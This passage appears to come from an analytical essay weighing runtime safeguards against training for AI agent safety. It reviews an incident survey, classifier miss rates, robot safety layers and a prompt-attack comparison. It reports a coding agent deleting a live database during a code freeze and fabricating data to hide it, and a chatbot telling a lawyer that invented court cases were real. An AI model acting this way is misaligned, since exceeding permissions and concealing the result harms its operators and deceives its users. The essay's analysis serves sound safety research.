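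The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning runs, not the deployed model. A sound safety case for training could rest mainly on the model having no internet connection. That argument no longer works once the model can reach customers' files and accounts, so the developer needs new evidence about the model and its safeguards.

### The argument for runtime safeguards first

Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, argue that developers have their priorities wrong. They say that training uses a limited set of examples to optimise an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and that nothing else stops an attacker who gets past it. A rule outside the model applies regardless of what the model has learned, and engineers can often fix a faulty rule within hours.

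Ng and colleagues propose a "contract" with two parts. The first blocks dangerous actions with measures such as permissions and containment. The second requires the agent to produce evidence that a program can check before a task counts as finished. For example, software could look up every court case in a legal brief before anyone files it. This would have caught the six invented cases that a New York lawyer submitted after a chatbot told him they were real. Such a check is simple enough that it might be nearly perfect, unlike a classifier that has to judge what a user meant. Only two of the 12 agent systems and test environments that Ng and colleagues examined had documented requirements of this kind.

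Their main evidence is a survey of 52 publicly reported incidents from March 2016 to January 2026. They judged that a runtime layer could have fully prevented 40 of them and partly prevented 11, and attributed only one mainly to the model's internal goals. In one well-known case, a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a live database during a code freeze, then created false data that hid the deletion. A rule that denied the agent permission to delete the database would have prevented the deletion.

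The survey supports adding such rules, but it can't establish that they matter more than training. In all 52 incidents, training failed to prevent harm. If training had prevented 99% of all attempted violations, the survey would include only failures from the remaining 1%, and training would look useless. The survey likewise leaves out the successes of existing runtime safeguards. It also depends on what people reported, and Ng and colleagues acknowledge that it over-represents English-language coverage.

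The coding compares real training with an imagined safeguard that catches every violation, but real safeguards miss some. If a classifier with auto mode's 17% miss rate had checked the 40 preventable incidents, about seven would still have happened. One could also imagine better training that would have prevented all 52 incidents. The survey also doesn't count the harmless actions that the extra safeguards would have blocked. Ng and colleagues describe the survey as evidence of a recurring pattern, not as causal proof for every incident.

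Their proposal still needs people to handle cases that no program can check. If a task has no clear standard of success, a person would have to approve any action that cannot safely be repeated. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, which is a reason not to rely heavily on human approval.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for robots in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*. They use a separate layer that checks actions, monitors them as they happen and organises recovery. In 1,000 simulated trials, the layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed after an action had started, the robot still continued unsafely in 22.2% of cases, compared with 100% without the layer. A designer would still want a policy that rarely got into those situations.

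The Trajectory Labs test allows a rough comparison of the two layers. Codex's automatic check reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol to about a third. But with the checks switched off in both products, attacks succeeded about 200 times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Anthropic's models. The choice of model mattered far more than the runtime check, although the test covered only one kind of attack and Anthropic paid for it.
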